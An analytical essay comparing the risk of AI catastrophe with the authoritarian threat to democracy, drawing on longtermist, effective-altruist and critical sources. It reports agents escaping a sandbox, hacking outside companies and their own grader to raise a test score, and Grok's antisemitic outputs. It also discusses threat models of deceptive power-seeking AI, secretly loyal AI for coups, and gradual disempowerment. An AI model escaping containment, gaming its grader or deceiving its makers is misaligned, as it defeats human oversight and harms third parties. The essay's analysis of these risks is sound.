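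Kremers's criticism is the most damaging to Mühlhoff's argument as a guide to setting priorities. Mühlhoff defends his broad definition of fascism by saying that a narrow one would make people recognise early forms too late. Kremers replies that the word sounds urgent because of Mussolini and Hitler, and that a writer who broadens it to cover every anti-democratic, violent and technology-loving ideology can't assume the same urgency applies. He is right that it can't be assumed. What Mühlhoff describes may be dangerous, but readers need a separate reason to think it is as dangerous as historical fascism.

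Kremers also complains that the book lumps different ideologies together. One difference, according to the German political monthly Blätter, is that technology libertarians want a minimal state and expensive space programmes, while the ethnic-nationalist right likes the state and has little interest in other planets. But Mühlhoff argues in his essay that separate currents of the far right deny any connection with one another for opportunistic reasons but strengthen each other in practice. Musk's help for the AfD shows that allies do not need to agree on everything.

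It is less clear that longtermism holds the alliance together. Mokre thinks that TESCREAL's followers play only marginal roles in the technology industry and Trump's government, though their ideas have some influence. The book's stronger evidence, in Mokre's view, is that the industry and the government share money and staff. *Digital Fascism and Digital Capitalism*, a 2026 article on political economy, similarly explains authoritarianism through the digital, financial and fossil-fuel businesses that pay for it. An interview about "Muskism" in Verfassungsblog (2026) traces Musk's power to governments' growing dependence on his services. If contracts and profits explain the alliance, refuting longtermism would not weaken it, and talk of extinction contributes little to the authoritarian threat.

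### Other versions of the argument

AlgorithmWatch accepts more of the case for concern about AI's future than Mühlhoff does. In the organisation's position paper, Michele Loi, Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously but refuse to make AGI the only focus. They object that a guess about AGI turns into a fixed assumption, so that people ask how to align a superintelligence and stop asking whether anyone should build it. They also think that longtermists favour dangers with short causal paths, which are easier to model, though they concede that this suspected bias needs empirical study. They describe a longer path, in which human rights violations erode democracy, the erosion of democracy leads to a failure of coordination, and that failure leaves societies unable to deal with existential threats. They consider this path about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI. Each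 extra step lowers the odds, however. If each of the three transitions had a chance of one half, the whole path would have a chance of one in eight. The same arithmetic applies to arguments for AI catastrophe, which also have several steps.

AlgorithmWatch's programme includes tools for assessing effects on fundamental rights, research on how language models behave in local settings, and journalism about AI's present harms. A donor could support this work without believing that fascism has returned. Mühlhoff wants democratic control of the AI industry, according to re:publica's *#rp26 speaker Rainer Mühlhoff*. He would also bring left-wing and conservative parties together to defend the rule of law.

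Émile Torres, who co-wrote the critique of TESCREAL that Mühlhoff uses, is a former longtermist who studies human extinction. Torres takes the end of humanity seriously, but calls longtermism a dangerous ideology in an interview with Menhard in *An odd and peculiar ideology*. Gebru and Torres also argue that engineers cannot properly test a system meant to do everything and should build systems for defined tasks instead, a restraint that many people who fear an AI catastrophe also want.

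Dan McQuillan, a lecturer at Goldsmiths in London, published *Resisting AI* in 2022, before ChatGPT and before Musk's alliance with Trump. He thinks the problem is the technique itself, because machine learning sorts people by statistical correlation, which lends itself to exclusion whoever is in charge. He puts his hopes in workers' and people's councils, while Mühlhoff thinks democratic societies can shape the technology. Engeler (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, is closer to McQuillan and calls AI incompatible with free societies by design. On that view, the Dutch scandal can be explained without fascists. But the view is hard to reconcile with harmless uses of AI, such as recognising tumours in X-ray images.

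Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor consider many of the predicted disasters real, whereas Mühlhoff sees stories of doom as a distraction. In a 2025 *Guardian* essay on "end times fascism", Klein and Taylor argue that parts of the American elite expect collapse and are preparing to survive it in bunkers, private cities or space, while their policies make it more likely. They condemn the powerful for giving up on preventing these disasters for everyone else. Their argument therefore gives no reason to dismiss a warning of catastrophe, but some reason to ask who would be left unprotected.

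### Does it matter who gains?

Loi and colleagues argue that longtermist ethics suits AI companies because it focuses on risks that don't threaten their profits. Either AI stays under control and the profits continue, or it escapes control and profits no longer matter. A company can also present its safety research as responsibility and avoid questions about present harms. Nosthoff and Maschewski (2025) refer to their earlier essay "Apokalypse als Businessmodell" ("The Apocalypse as a Business Model").

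There is evidence for this suspicion. In May 2023 Sam Altman signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but imposed no costs on his company, OpenAI. The following month *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act that would have imposed costs on it.

But an idea can be true even if someone profits from it, as makers of smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire. A speaker's interest only makes their testimony weaker evidence. To take invented figures, suppose a listener gives a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. If executives would warn of it with a probability of 60% when the danger was real and 50% when it was not, their warning should raise her estimate only to about 12%. If an employee who loses money by speaking would warn with a probability of 40% in the first case and 10% in the second,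 his warning should raise it to about 31%. She should therefore discount Altman's warning without treating it as evidence of safety. Mühlhoff's thesis has sold very well, and his interest in it likewise does not make it false.

Many people who warn of AI catastrophe also oppose the AI companies. In acTVism's *Forscher warnt „Uebermenschliche KI wuerde uns alle toeten* (2025), a researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone complains that the companies are openly rushing to build it. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak about the technology's dangers. Loi and colleagues count the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as a pessimistic determinist, citing an article in which he demands that governments shut down advanced AI development. But someone who wants governments to stop a technology does not think it inevitable, and no AI company could profit from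 his proposal.

Two of the magnates whom Mühlhoff names are hostile to warnings of AI catastrophe. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 2023 lists both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the ideas of a campaign against technology, which puts Yudkowsky and Mühlhoff on the same side. Thiel, as Loi and colleagues note, believes that technology is stagnating and fears a world government that would slow it further. Musk fits the theory best, since he has warned of AI catastrophe, founded an AI company and supported the AfD.

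Mühlhoff's best reply is that he criticises promises that AI will save humanity as much as predictions that it will destroy it. Both make AI seem immensely powerful, which attracts investors and makes governments eager to buy it. This is a good defence of his attack on hype, but it doesn't support the claim that warnings of extinction serve the far right in particular, since some of the far right's richest allies are fighting those warnings.

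Loi and colleagues also point to the money behind those warnings. They report that Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that a fellowship it funded placed an adviser with one of the senators who led the US Senate's work on AI policy. heise online's *Missing Link* criticizes effective altruists for not counting climate change as an existential threat on the grounds that it is unlikely to kill everyone. A small group of donors can influence which dangers politicians hear about, which is a fair democratic concern. But Open Philanthropy's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, have given heavily to Trump's opponents. Loi and colleagues also acknowledge in a note that the longtermists William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse list AI-enabled autocracies among the "grand challenges" ahead.

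Survey experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people and found no such effect on readers. Critics can answer that the experiments measured readers' concern, and that such talk could still affect what legislatures debate and what foundations fund.

The technical evidence does not depend on anyone's ideology either. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Critics can reply that a badly secured test calls for corporate accountability, and that a break-in is far from extinction. Both points are fair, but accountability requires someone who can control the system, and its owner may be unable to. Mokre recalls that after an update intended to make Musk's chatbot Grok less politically correct, it spread antisemitic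 conspiracy theories and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk's politics influenced the update, yet his company apologised for the result and removed posts. Both his aims and his weak control over the product contributed to the harm.

A donor in Vienna who is persuaded by the evidence on Musk, Palantir and automated benefits has a good reason to pay for lawsuits against unlawful surveillance. She would have reason to give nothing to research on loss of control only if she also believed that the risk is small or that the research does not work, and facts about who owns the companies cannot establish either.

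## The case for putting AI risk first

Few writers say outright that AI is a greater danger than fascism. One did so on the progressive American news site Common Dreams, in response to *Time* magazine's choice of the "architects of AI" as its Person of the Year for 2025. *Time* chose Hitler for 1938 because of his influence, and the writer expects history to judge that AI in 2025 was "an even bigger threat to humanity than Trump's brand of fascism". This ranking relies partly on a worry about democracy, since much of the piece is about money in politics. The writer cites polls in which 53% of Americans are wary of unchecked AI and a majority see billionaires, many of them enriched by the AI boom, as a threat to democracy, and complains that neither large party speaks for these people.

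Longtermists and people in the AI industry have developed a fuller case, in which loss of control matters more than the wealth of the owners.

### A loss that nobody could reverse

Toby Ord makes the argument from scale in *The Precipice* (2020). Of the existential risks he examines, he considers AI with the wrong goals the largest this century.

In his explanation, an AI system could seek power without hating people. Nobody yet knows how to write human values into an AI system, so its designers have to train it towards something simpler. A system able to plan ahead could work out that it will fail if someone switches it off, and that money, computing power and copies of itself would help it achieve almost any goal. It would then have a reason to deceive its makers and gain power. It could do this over the internet by breaking into computers and by paying or persuading people. If it were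 much more capable than humans, they might never regain control.

Ord draws on a comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who in 1984 asked readers to imagine peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time. The Nazis murdered millions of people and started a war that killed tens of millions, yet West Germany held free elections four years after their defeat. Ord adds that people usually learn to manage dangers by trial and error, which is impossible if humanity cannot recover from the first error.

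The permanence of extinction makes it worse, but how much worse depends on how long humanity would survive if it avoided extinction this century. The philosopher David Thorstad has shown that a high risk can make preventing extinction less valuable than it seems. The table gives the number of centuries humanity can expect to survive, using invented figures and assuming a 20% risk of extinction this century.

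| Risk in each later century | Expected centuries now | Expected centuries if this century's risk falls to zero | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 800 | 1,000 | 200 |

If the danger stays high in later centuries, removing this century's risk adds only one century of survival on average. The enormous values in longtermist arguments therefore depend on the danger falling after this century. Some longtermists expect safe advanced AI to make later centuries safer, but this remains a hope because nobody has built such AI.

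Critics also say that concern for billions of future people neglects people alive today. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) adds that preventing extinction can look like a neutral priority, since hardly anyone favours extinction, and that this lets decision-makers avoid democratic disputes over harms that are harder to count.

The case can also rest solely on the risk to people alive today. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic of longtermism urged small donors to return to global health, animal welfare and climate change, because nobody can check estimates of extinction risk against experience or easily see whether work to reduce it succeeds. A commenter who doubts that AGI is near replied that the movement's turn to AI has little to do with the far future, because many members now think AGI will probably arrive within 20 years and might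 kill people alive today. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Someone who cares only about the present generation can take that figure seriously, but still needs a good reason to believe the 1% estimate.

### The ranking by 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours has considered AI risk the world's most pressing problem since 2016. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, co-founder Benjamin Todd recalls that the organization began with global health, and that it recommended work on pandemics before COVID-19 and on AI before ChatGPT.

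In *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, 80,000 Hours says that the risks it now ranks highest include people losing control of autonomous systems and dictators using AI to concentrate power, and that very few people work on them. Its top category therefore includes one form of authoritarianism and partly covers the fear of a permanent dictatorship in Europe.

80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) explains that in June 2025 the organisation merged its separate categories into a more unified ranking and removed "meta" problems, including the improvement of institutional decision-making. It still considers these very important but regards them as ways of solving other problems. Valuing democracy mainly as a precondition for other work is a "meta" argument of this kind, which the ranking no longer covers.

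The ranking is a matter of judgement. In *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a staff member explained that staff and outside advisers give their personal rankings in surveys, with no formal vote afterwards. The staff member decides how to combine the answers and admits to having an outsized influence as a result. AI's top place therefore reflects the considered opinion of people who have studied the question for years, most of whom accept the movement's way of comparing problems.

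### Does extinction still come first?

Longtermists have begun to disagree about how much the case should depend on extinction. In 2026 one of them asked on the Effective Altruism Forum why so many colleagues now worried about outcomes that humanity would survive, such as a small group seizing power using AI.

The author keeps extinction first mainly because almost everything people do "washes out". The effects fade within years or centuries, so nobody can predict what a reform today will do to the world in a million years. Extinction is an exception because its effect never fades. The author also thinks an AI with alien goals is more likely than a human tyrant to end humanity, since a tyrant usually has uses for other people.

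But the author sees good reasons for the shift. AI systems have turned out to understand human wishes fairly well, and when they misbehave, their motives are often recognisable, as when a system cheats to finish a task. More people work on the problem than before, so one more person may add less. AI is also advancing slowly enough for ambitious people to plan a seizure of power, and perhaps too fast for governments to prevent it. American government is also in worse condition than longtermists had expected at this stage.

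The author also suspects less respectable causes. Power concentration worries many people who find extinction far-fetched, so emphasising it helps hold a larger coalition together. Some longtermists may also be following the mood around them. The author came to give somewhat more weight to other dangers, but without much confidence.

William MacAskill replied that the debate should not centre on extinction. He expects humanity to survive in most cases where AI takes power from it, because today's civilisation uses a minute fraction of the solar system's resources, and even a slight preference for keeping some people alive could be enough for a powerful AI to do so. He sees AI safety as a question of who guides the future. Another participant disagreed, and thought extinction the most likely result once people had lost power. A third expected a violent takeover to kill either very few people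 or nearly everyone. These are guesses about the motives of systems that do not exist, and no experiment can yet show which is right.

MacAskill also reported a survey at a February meeting on existential security, in which respondents ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power above misaligned AI. Only 16 people answered, and he warned that they were probably not representative. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, he argues that the movement should add such neglected subjects to its work on AI safety.

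If he is right, AI can still come first, because an AI that ruled over survivors for ever would also be a permanent loss. But the case against political causes becomes weaker. Extinction differs in kind from anything a European far-right party is likely to do, while who guides the future is close to what elections are supposed to decide.

### Faster than an electoral term

People who put AI first argue that the technology could transform politics before the next regular European Parliament election in 2029. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He points out that within four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major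 AI companies. In January 2026 he wrote that world-transforming AI could be two years away, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*.

Events are better evidence than forecasts by the head of an AI company, who has reasons to call his product powerful. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment and reached the open internet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and had forced OpenAI to pause training.

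A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Signing probably carried little risk for them, because OpenAI itself supported the aim in a statement that the blogger Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The letter is good evidence that many insiders take the danger seriously, though a resignation would be stronger evidence.

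In September Amodei went further and called for AI companies to slow down now, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first is that AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors. This process, known as recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second is the July attack, in which the agents acted as a collective, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack into the "grader" that evaluated their performance. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He estimates the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, but concedes that the July attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

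The critic who recommended global health had earlier objected that there was no evidence yet of AI systems pursuing goals on their own. The July attack disproved this, since agents acted on their own against outside companies, although their goal was a better score on a test set by the system's makers. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI* describes the incident as perhaps the most important early warning about AI risk so far. The incident shows that agents can get past the limits their makers set, but it does not establish when world-transforming AI will arrive or how likely extinction is.

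It also bears on the complaint about weak feedback. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models sometimes cheat, deceive and attack, so researchers can test whether a new training method makes them do so less often. These tests give quick feedback, but they cannot show whether the method will still work on a system clever enough to recognise a test. Defenders of democracy have a similar difficulty, because they can count the journalists they helped but cannot observe whether they prevented a breakdown.

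Even on Amodei's timetable, some important elections come first. France chooses a president in April 2027, and the winner would be in office when Amodei's two years run out. A short timetable weakens the case for slow work such as civic education, which might take a generation to change how people vote. But it may strengthen the case for work on the next election, because its winners may have to deal with the technology.

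### Scarce specialists

Millions of Europeans already vote, demonstrate and join parties, but few people can test whether an AI model is deceiving its makers or draft a workable rule about how companies train it. The argument is that one more AI safety specialist therefore makes more difference than one more demonstrator.

Effective altruists have applied this reasoning to themselves in *Is American democracy at risk?*, a discussion on their forum. One commenter saw little evidence that the movement's skills transfer to politics, and advised members, many of whom have a background in science or engineering, to find and support people who are good at politics. Another thought that fighting authoritarianism was neither neglected nor especially tractable for the movement. A third doubted that more intelligence would have helped the Democrats in 2024, since the hard part was getting a party to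 act against the wishes of its most loyal supporters.

Others answered that campaigns also need people who will tell them what the polling data really shows. One participant, who advises donors on democracy, wanted the movement to apply its existing skills to democracy as it had to global health, by finding the most effective organisations and funding risky new ones.

*Why isn't anti-fascism a bigger topic at EAG events*, by the landscape builder from Toronto, lists comparative advantage, fear of partisan quarrels and the difficulty of running controlled trials on preventing fascism among the objections to anti-fascist work. In the comments, an organiser of an unofficial democracy event said that the Centre for Effective Altruism had not allowed talks on democracy at its San Francisco conference. The centre cited its tax-exempt status, but the organiser suspected it feared the Trump administration.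 If the organiser is right, the movement's lack of political experience is partly its own choice.

The claim that AI work needs scarce people is also hard to reconcile with some of the movement's recruiting. The forum post *Longtermists should work on AI* argues that AI safety and governance need such a wide range of skills that even most longtermists trained in biology should switch to them. If nearly anyone can contribute, only some of the jobs need rare people. Defending democracy also takes specialists who are as hard to replace as many AI researchers, such as lawyers who know how to bring a case about judicial independence before the European Court of Human Rights.

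Fit can still settle the matter for a machine-learning engineer, who would probably waste her training by handing out leaflets.

### If AI decides who rules

The most radical argument for putting AI first is that it will determine the outcome of every other political struggle. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, applies this argument to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any person. In the author's view, democracy depends on no individual being able to overpower everyone else, and whoever controls an ASI could do that. If the head of a military research programme built the first one and refused to hand it over, parliament could pass a law and the president could send troops, but the ASI could defeat the troops. It would not matter whether a democracy or a dictatorship had built the system. If so, protecting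 today's institutions would achieve little unless someone also dealt with the technology that could overthrow them.

*The realpolitik AI* calls for a political ceasefire on every issue except the future of democracy in an age of AI. Its author hopes that a society that learns to govern itself alongside machines could settle its other disputes later. But a ceasefire requires both sides to stop. If a government were replacing judges, its opponents would give up the courts by suspending their resistance for the sake of AI policy.

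A commenter on *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* disputes the first step of the post's argument. The commenter argues that dozens of serious developers in rival countries are racing one another, so a single winner is not the obvious result. Military superiority also did not give the United States political control of Vietnam, Afghanistan or Iraq, because governing a society requires people's cooperation. The objection is strong if the leading developer is only a few months ahead, but weaker if its AI could do the work of soldiers and officials.

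The superintelligence post also shows why political work cannot be put off. It describes two ways democracy might survive. Many people could have access to powerful AI while progress stays slow, or a superintelligent AI could itself refuse orders that violate civil liberties. To make the second more likely, the post suggests laws that open AI training to inspection and require developers to steer their systems towards democratic values. Only a functioning state could pass and enforce such laws, and it would have to do so before the developers became too powerful to inspect.

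Elected governments set much of AI policy, which is the most serious difficulty for anyone who would leave democracy until later. A commenter on *Why the 2024 election matters* asked whether Trump's anti-democratic tendencies had much to do with existential risk from AI. Someone replied that Trump might be in charge when a company deployed AGI, and might have to negotiate with other countries about it.

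The response to Amodei's plan supports that answer. He proposed that companies admit independent evaluators, that companies in democracies coordinate their pace with government support, and that democracies then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Altman and other rivals backed him. But Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold China back.

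Other elected politicians wanted stricter rules. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three American state laws on AI safety urged the companies to coordinate until safety research caught up. Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the employees' letter and called for mandatory rules in his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

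To avoid delay, Amodei has asked companies to set common standards voluntarily while legislators work, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. By November he was also proposing a law that would require risk assessments, outside audits and limits on how far AI may improve itself (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He still opposes halting AI development entirely, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

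A person who puts AI risk first therefore has a practical interest in who governs, but that interest does not always match the defence of democracy. Trump won an election and refused to slow AI down, and another freely elected government could do the same. The European Parliament and the member states adopted the AI Act in 2024, which requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A democratic majority could weaken those requirements without harming the courts or the press, and a person who puts AI risk first would have to oppose that majority.

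## The case that AI and authoritarian power are one problem

Some researchers refuse to rank AI risk against the danger to democracy because they think advanced AI could remove the obstacles that have usually kept people from seizing absolute power or holding it permanently. *AI's Democracy Dilemma*, a collection in the Journal of Democracy, includes essays by scholars of both democracy and AI. The political scientist David Altman fears that synthetic persuasion will swamp public debate, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio calls for action to protect democracy, human rights and human existence. Danielle Allen and Glen Weyl warn that democracies could lose control of key state functions, or that a few people could come to dominate politics and the economy.

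This position is mainly about people who use AI to gain or keep power, and only secondarily about AI systems that escape everyone's control. Its strength depends on how AI would help such people.

### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

A president who wants to arrest the opposition needs officers to pass on the order, soldiers to carry it out and clerks to keep paying the soldiers. Any of them can refuse. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the East German security forces let about 70,000 demonstrators march past them, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers held back, and members of parliament got inside and voted against the decree within hours.

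The more helpers a plot needs, the more likely it is to fail. Suppose a single refusal is enough to stop a coup, and each helper independently has a 98% chance of going along. The chance that nobody refuses is about 13% with 100 helpers and about 82% with ten. Real people watch one another, so one refusal can set off many, and general obedience can discourage doubters from refusing. In Belarus in 2020, most of the security forces obeyed, and Alexander Lukashenko survived months of mass protest.

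Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, that AI more capable than people would allow a very small group, or even one person, to take over an established democracy with few or no human helpers. They identify three risk factors.

A head of government or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. If no human soldiers remained, their right to refuse unlawful orders would no longer protect anyone.

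The leader of an AI company could also build a system with a secret loyalty. It would pass the buyer's tests and work normally in the army or the civil service until its maker told it to act. If AI systems helped to build their successors, they could give them the same loyalty. The technology magnates Mühlhoff describes could do this without an alliance with a politician.

A few executives or officials might also have sole access to the most capable systems for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. They would have the equivalent of a huge expert staff, while their opponents relied on human advisers.

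Under the safeguards proposed against these risks, companies would train their systems to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders check the systems for secret loyalties, and share their best models with several institutions. Governments would define which uses of AI are legitimate, supervise the leading developers, and buy systems for critical tasks from more than one supplier. In an interview with Qureshi in December 2025, Hadshar supported giving several branches of government access to the best AI. A parliament could then use it to examine how a ministry was using its own systems.

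80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* admits that people in authority might remove these safeguards once they become inconvenient. A rule that police robots must obey the courts is of little use if the government controls the judges and nobody can report that the government has changed the robots' software. The technical safeguards therefore rely on some of the institutions that defenders of democracy want to protect.

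Research that makes AI more obedient could make it easier for a person to seize power, unless the systems also refuse certain orders. An essay on the forum LessWrong, also called *Extreme power concentration*, considers a case in which researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what its operators want. That would prevent many accidents, but a would-be dictator also wants AI that does what he says.

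One commenter on the coup report connects the two dangers more directly. Plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power for them, and could not easily use other people to supervise those systems. If the systems had goals of their own, they could keep the power for themselves. Some human coups could therefore lead to loss of control over AI, though this argument does not apply well to cases in which AI escapes its makers without any human plot.

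This argument assumes AI far more capable than today's. Armies still need people to repair vehicles, move fuel and hold cities. Even an AI system that plans well cannot do those jobs without machines that do not yet exist in large numbers. The danger would grow gradually as commanders automated more of their forces.

### When ordinary people's work loses its value

Automation might weaken democracy without any coup. A 2021 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum notes that states have existed for about 5,000 years and that nearly all of them were dictatorships until democracy spread in the last two centuries. Drawing on the work of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, the essay suggests that industry may be part of the reason democracy spread.

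In their theory, elites accept democracy when resisting it would be worse for them. Great landowners had a lot to lose, because a popular government could divide their estates among the peasants. Factory owners had less to lose, because a factory cut into pieces produces nothing, they could build the next one abroad, and they benefited from public schools that educated their workers. They also had more to fear from refusing reform, since workers crowded into cities could strike or riot, and the mass armies of the industrial age relied on workers as soldiers.

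Suppose, using invented figures, that an elite would lose 20 units to taxes under democracy and 30 to strikes and unrest if it refused democracy, so it accepts. Once machines do the work and police the streets, the losses from refusing might fall to 5. Taxes under democracy might rise to 40, because most voters would live on welfare and could see that the owners' wealth had little to do with merit. The elite would then do better to refuse.

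The forum essay describes the present as a valley between industrialisation and widespread automation, in which conditions happen to suit democracy. Its author estimated that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, there is about an 80% chance that a much smaller share of people will live under democracy than today. A commenter preferred to stay closer to 50% until someone had counted how often two-century trends reverse. That caution is sensible, and a thousand-year forecast gives a donor almost no information about the 2030s.

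*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to the economy, culture and the state, on a timescale that could be much shorter. It describes two ways people keep these systems working for them. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting. The other is the systems' dependence on people, since an economy needs workers and customers, and a state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In the United States, about 60% of national output has gone to labour for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than elections, although hardly anyone notices it because nobody has seen a state without it.

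The process Kulveit and colleagues describe can happen without anyone intending harm. Companies that let AI make decisions grow faster than companies that insist on human approval, so the cautious ones copy them or fail. Wages fall as a share of the economy, and governments come to depend on taxes from AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare these governments with oil-rich states, which can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and have less reason to listen to everyone else. Elections continue, but ministers ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to word them, and voters can no longer follow the reasoning.

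The most natural remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, would prevent hunger but leave citizens dependent on a state that hardly depends on them. In the worst case, people would lose control of even the resources they need to survive, which is why Kulveit and colleagues consider this loss of influence an existential risk. They suggest measuring it, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, but concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

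Some European cases give reason to doubt the theory. Norway earns a large part of its public revenue from oil and gas and is still among the world's most democratic countries, probably because it was a stable democracy before it found the oil. Pensioners do little paid work and no military service, yet governments treat them carefully because they vote. Institutions can evidently outlast the bargaining power that helped create them. A defender of the theory could answer that pensioners live among workers whose taxes pay for the pensions, and that Norway still needs its citizens to work, so neither case shows what would happen in a fully automated country.

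Greater wealth might also help sustain democracy. The political scientist Carles Boix, in *AI and democracy*, argues that democracy requires voters who can accept losing an election, which depends on how much better democracy is for them than the alternative. Incomes in advanced economies are now ten to fifteen times what they were when industrialisation began. If automation made everyone richer still, the losers of an election would have less reason to fight. But everyone would get richer only if the owners of the machines shared the proceeds, and the argument about bargaining power gives reason to fear they would not.

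Petr Jedlička (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, a paper from the Czech Academy of Sciences. He finds it implausible that societies would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In the feedback loops that Kulveit and colleagues describe, each loss of influence leads to the next, and none works in the other direction. Jedlička points out that people act on what they expect, as when depositors ruin a sound bank because they believe it will fail. He therefore expects the prospect of advanced AI to provoke major conflict, possibly before the technology arrives.

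He is probably right about the resistance. Kulveit and colleagues consider it, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion against it. Strikes, one of the main forms of resistance, also lose their force as employers need fewer workers. So a quiet drift is less likely, but the public would not necessarily win. A frightened public might slow automation, or elect a strongman who promises to protect its jobs.

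### Autocracies that do not end

AI could also help rulers who already have power. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) treats totalitarian rule as a possible global catastrophe. In an excerpt he posted in Econlib's *What the Future* (2005), he asks whether such regimes are inherently short-lived or were merely unlucky. Military defeat ended Hitler's regime after less than 13 years, and China turned towards a market economy after Mao Zedong's death. Caplan thinks that if rulers could learn to avoid these failures, totalitarianism would be among the most important catastrophes to prevent. He regards succession as the key to a long-lived regime. While free countries exist, likely successors come into contact with them and may lose faith in the system.

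*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly names war, resistance and failed succession as the usual causes of collapse. AI might reduce each of these threats. Automated weapons could deter an invader, and a ruler could use the same surveillance to find opponents and monitor possible heirs. In principle, an AI system could keep enforcing a ruler's instructions after his death. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, adds persuasion to the tools that could help authoritarian leaders entrench themselves. Effective propaganda would reduce opposition to their rule.

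Part of this is documented in the Chinese region of Xinjiang. Police there have used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and officials' home visits, and flags some people as suspicious. In 2019, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published an internal bulletin about the platform as part of the China Cables, a set of leaked documents. According to the bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", their term for the internment camps, and held another 706 on criminal charges.

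The platform let the police search a whole population quickly, but human officers still knocked on doors and guarded the camps. Xinjiang is therefore good evidence that data analysis can make repression faster and broader, but weak evidence that a state can already carry it out without people who might refuse to take part. It also shows that the possibility of refusal gives a minority little protection when the police come largely from outside it or fear for themselves.

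The limits of surveillance are easier to see elsewhere in China. Valentin Weber, another contributor to the *Journal of Democracy* collection, concludes that the party-state still cannot control human unpredictability. Surveillance did not prevent protests against the pandemic lockdowns in several large cities in November 2022, and the government lifted most of the restrictions within weeks. Police later traced some of the protesters through their phones, which may have made further protests less likely.

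### Who has changed priorities

In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, William MacAskill proposes that effective altruism take on the whole transition to a society with AGI. His list of causes includes AI-enabled coups, gradual disempowerment and "democracy preservation", as well as the welfare of AI systems and the governance of space. About 15% of the movement's people would work outside its established causes for now, rising to 30% or more. He generally expects additional people in these new areas to do more good than additional people in technical AI safety.

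MacAskill makes several concessions. Few organisations in these fields could employ newcomers, so he expects most people to prepare now and switch later. The work would be less useful if AGI arrived within about three years. People who consider an AI takeover very likely may care about little besides preventing it, which is close to the argument for keeping extinction first. He also lists coups, disempowerment and democracy separately. His list supports a broader portfolio, but someone could accept that and still believe that each of the three needs its own money and specialists.

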